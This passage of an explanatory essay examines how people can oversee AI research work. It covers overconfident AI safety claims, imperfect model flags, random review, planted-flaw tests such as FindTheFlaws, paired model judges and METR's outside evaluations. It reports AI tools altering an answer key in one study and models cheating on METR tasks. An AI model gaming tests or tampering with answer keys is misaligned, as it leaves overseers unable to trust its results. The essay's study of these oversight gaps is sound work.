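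A more advanced AI might be sincerely overconfident that its method for controlling an even more capable successor will work, and persuade its developers to go ahead. Inspecting its internal activity for signs of deception might reveal nothing, because it would believe what it said. Small amounts of overconfidence can also add up. Suppose the case that the successor is safe depends on ten separate results, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 35%. If the AI thinks each has a 97% chance, it will put the chance for all ten at 74%.

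Sceptics reply that an AI capable of such research would notice its own overconfidence after a few failures and correct for it. Overconfidence might also keep an AI from becoming that capable, because it would waste time on approaches that don't work. This is plausible for work where failures come quickly, such as code that has to run. But an AI may get no feedback on whether a safety method works for a future system until someone builds that system. And an AI that lowered all its confidence scores by ten points would be better calibrated but no better at telling which of the ten results was wrong.

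### What imperfect flags still save

A flag doesn't have to be perfect to save people time. In the example of the 1,000 reports, reviewers would have to read 450 reports at random to reduce the number of weak ones to 110, but only 130 if they read the flagged ones. The flags save a little work even on misleading reports, since reviewers would have to read 200 reports at random to find 20, the number the model flagged. By DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's reasoning, a model that never asks for help passes on its errors and one that always asks saves no work, so even a rough signal can be better than either.

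This is a good reason to use flags to decide what to read first, but a weaker reason to leave the rest unread, especially in research. If a company decided its next model was safe because of one of the 80 unflagged misleading reports, the hours saved on the others would hardly make up for it. The company could instead use some of the saved time to read work the model didn't flag.

How people handle flags also affects how much work the flags save. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that each flag state what is at stake, the evidence, the options and why the software can't decide by itself. A doctor who sees "This summary may be incomplete" has to read the whole trial report, but can deal with "I left out a side effect and am not sure whether it matters to you" in a minute. The guide also warns that a percentage can't serve as a review policy until someone works out how many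 cases it means. Reviewing 13% of reports is manageable at 1,000 reports a month, which means 130 reviews, but at 100,000 it means 13,000.

### Random review of unflagged work

The most direct way to learn what the flags miss is to review a random sample of the unflagged work. If the reviewers read 87 of the 870 unflagged reports, they should find about eight that are misleading and three with factual errors. They would correct only a tenth of the remaining faults, but they would learn that most of these are misleading reports rather than factual errors, which they couldn't learn from the flags alone.

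Finding 11 weak reports in a sample of 87 gives an estimate of 12.6%, but the true rate could easily be from 7% to 21%. Small samples are even less informative about rare, serious faults. If the reviewers found nothing wrong in 87 reports, up to about 3.4% of the unflagged reports could still be weak, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 reports, all of them sound. A company could review a larger share of the work in which errors would do the most harm, and a smaller share of the rest.

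Random review works well for factual errors because the reviewer can look things up. To catch a misleading report, the reviewer has to read the source and know what the reader needs. Reviewers who checked only facts would find the three errors and pass all eight misleading reports. If they noticed only four of the misleading reports, they would underestimate the problem by half. If the experts on a research project share the same mistaken assumption, the review could find nothing wrong with the sample.

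Reviewers may also read less carefully if they know the model raised no concerns. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that they record an independent judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. A company could therefore mix flagged and unflagged reports and hide the flags until the reviewer has finished. This would also show how often reviewers who hadn't seen the flags found no problem in the flagged reports.

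### Planting flaws with known answers

Random review can't show how many faults the reviewers miss, but a company can find out by slipping in work with known flaws and counting how many they catch. The same method can test a model's flags. For example, a hospital could take 50 sound trial summaries, delete a serious harm from each, and show the model both versions. If the model flagged 10 of the altered summaries and 2 of the originals, its detection rate would be 20% and its false-alarm rate 4%.

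Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled material for tests of this kind in *FindTheFlaws*. They wanted to know whether a checker that rejects a flawed solution has found the real problem, because one that is right for the wrong reasons may fail on harder work. The collection has five sets of questions with long worked solutions, and experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified what was wrong with it.

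- The medical set uses exam questions, with solutions written by language models and reviewed by clinicians.
- The science set uses graduate-level questions. Experts wrote the flawed solutions.
- The mathematics set has step-by-step solutions by language models, based on questions that call for known theorems.
- The programming set has arguments for and against the correctness of short Python programs.
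- The fifth set covers law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, with a separate verdict on each sentence.

The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to judge whether solutions were correct or flawed, and to identify the error in flawed ones. They scored the first task with F1, using correct solutions as the positive class. For the second, another model compared each answer with the experts' description of the error. The table gives the best model's score in each column and the score of experts who did the same task.

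| What the models judged | Correct or flawed, best model (F1) | Identified the error, best model | Identified the error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate science | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict for the wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
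| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. A wrong verdict gives a checker a reason to look for an error, but these verdicts were correct. The human score was even lower, partly because the experts often disagreed about what was wrong. AI research could produce similar cases, such as a study that correctly concludes that a safety method works but relies on an experiment that doesn't support that conclusion. Someone who used the same reasoning on another method could be badly misled.

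Recognizing that a solution was flawed and finding the flaw were also partly separate skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognized flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at finding the flaws. Such a model could be right that a solution was flawed but point the reviewer to the wrong paragraph, so a company should score the explanation as well as the flag.

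Reference answers seem to help with finding errors. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct and the flawed solutions to the science questions and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the experts 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without the correct solution. For real work, there is usually no correct version to compare against, but a checklist of what a good report contains might offer some of the same benefit.

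The low human scores suggest that companies should test their reviewers as well as their models. If one clinician finds a third of the errors in a set of difficult answers, sending flagged work to one clinician won't correct most of the errors. The scores don't prove that the models judge better than a careful team of experts, because the medical score comes from one clinician, while several contributed to the verdicts used for marking.

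*FindTheFlaws* is most informative about errors of fact and reasoning. Its flawed solutions mostly fail because they are wrong, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice that a true summary omits a serious harm. The models also judged work that the researchers supplied, and a model may judge its own work less accurately, as GPT-5 did when it rated code it had just written. The errors in the medical set all came from models, but people introduced many of the others, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not resemble the mistakes models naturally make.

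A company that wants to test for misleading work therefore has to plant some, preferably by altering the model's own reports. If it planted only omissions of side effects, it would catch a model that ignores side effects but miss one that fails to mention that the trial excluded patients over sixty. The company also has to keep the answers where the models can't change them, because AI tools altered an answer key in the study on overconfidence.

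### Another model and outside tests

A second model can read everything, which people can't. Lu and colleagues found that a second model helps more if it comes from a different family. But if both models treat fainting as a minor detail, they will both approve the doctor's summary.

A model's flags also need checking. In *CRISS* (2026), a study of a chatbot for people who code cancer records, two models judged the chatbot's answers, and a flag counted only if both raised it. One flag was for citing a rule, page or standard that doesn't exist. People who reviewed the flagged answers found that some contained no invented citation, including some that drew on general knowledge of coding practice. The two judges disagreed more about this flag than about any other.

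Requiring two judges to agree before flagging a report reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose each judge catches 60% of weak reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree, they will flag 36% of the weak reports and 1% of the sound ones, compared with 84% and 19% if either judge's flag is enough. The second rule suits an overseer who worries more about missed faults than wasted reviews. If both judges miss the same kind of fault, neither rule will catch it.

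Outside evaluators can run tests that the developer didn't design, but their results also depend on disputable choices. eWeek (2026) reports that METR estimated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks 11.3 hours long if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. An overseer needs to know how the evaluators scored cheating as well as the final result.

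A benchmark score is most useful for finding factual errors and other faults that can be checked against a clear answer. To find misleading or badly designed work, an evaluator usually has to read it and ask why the model measured one thing and not another, as METR did with Mythos 5. Others can't check such a judgement as easily, particularly when the evidence is confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers outside the two organisations can't examine that evidence.
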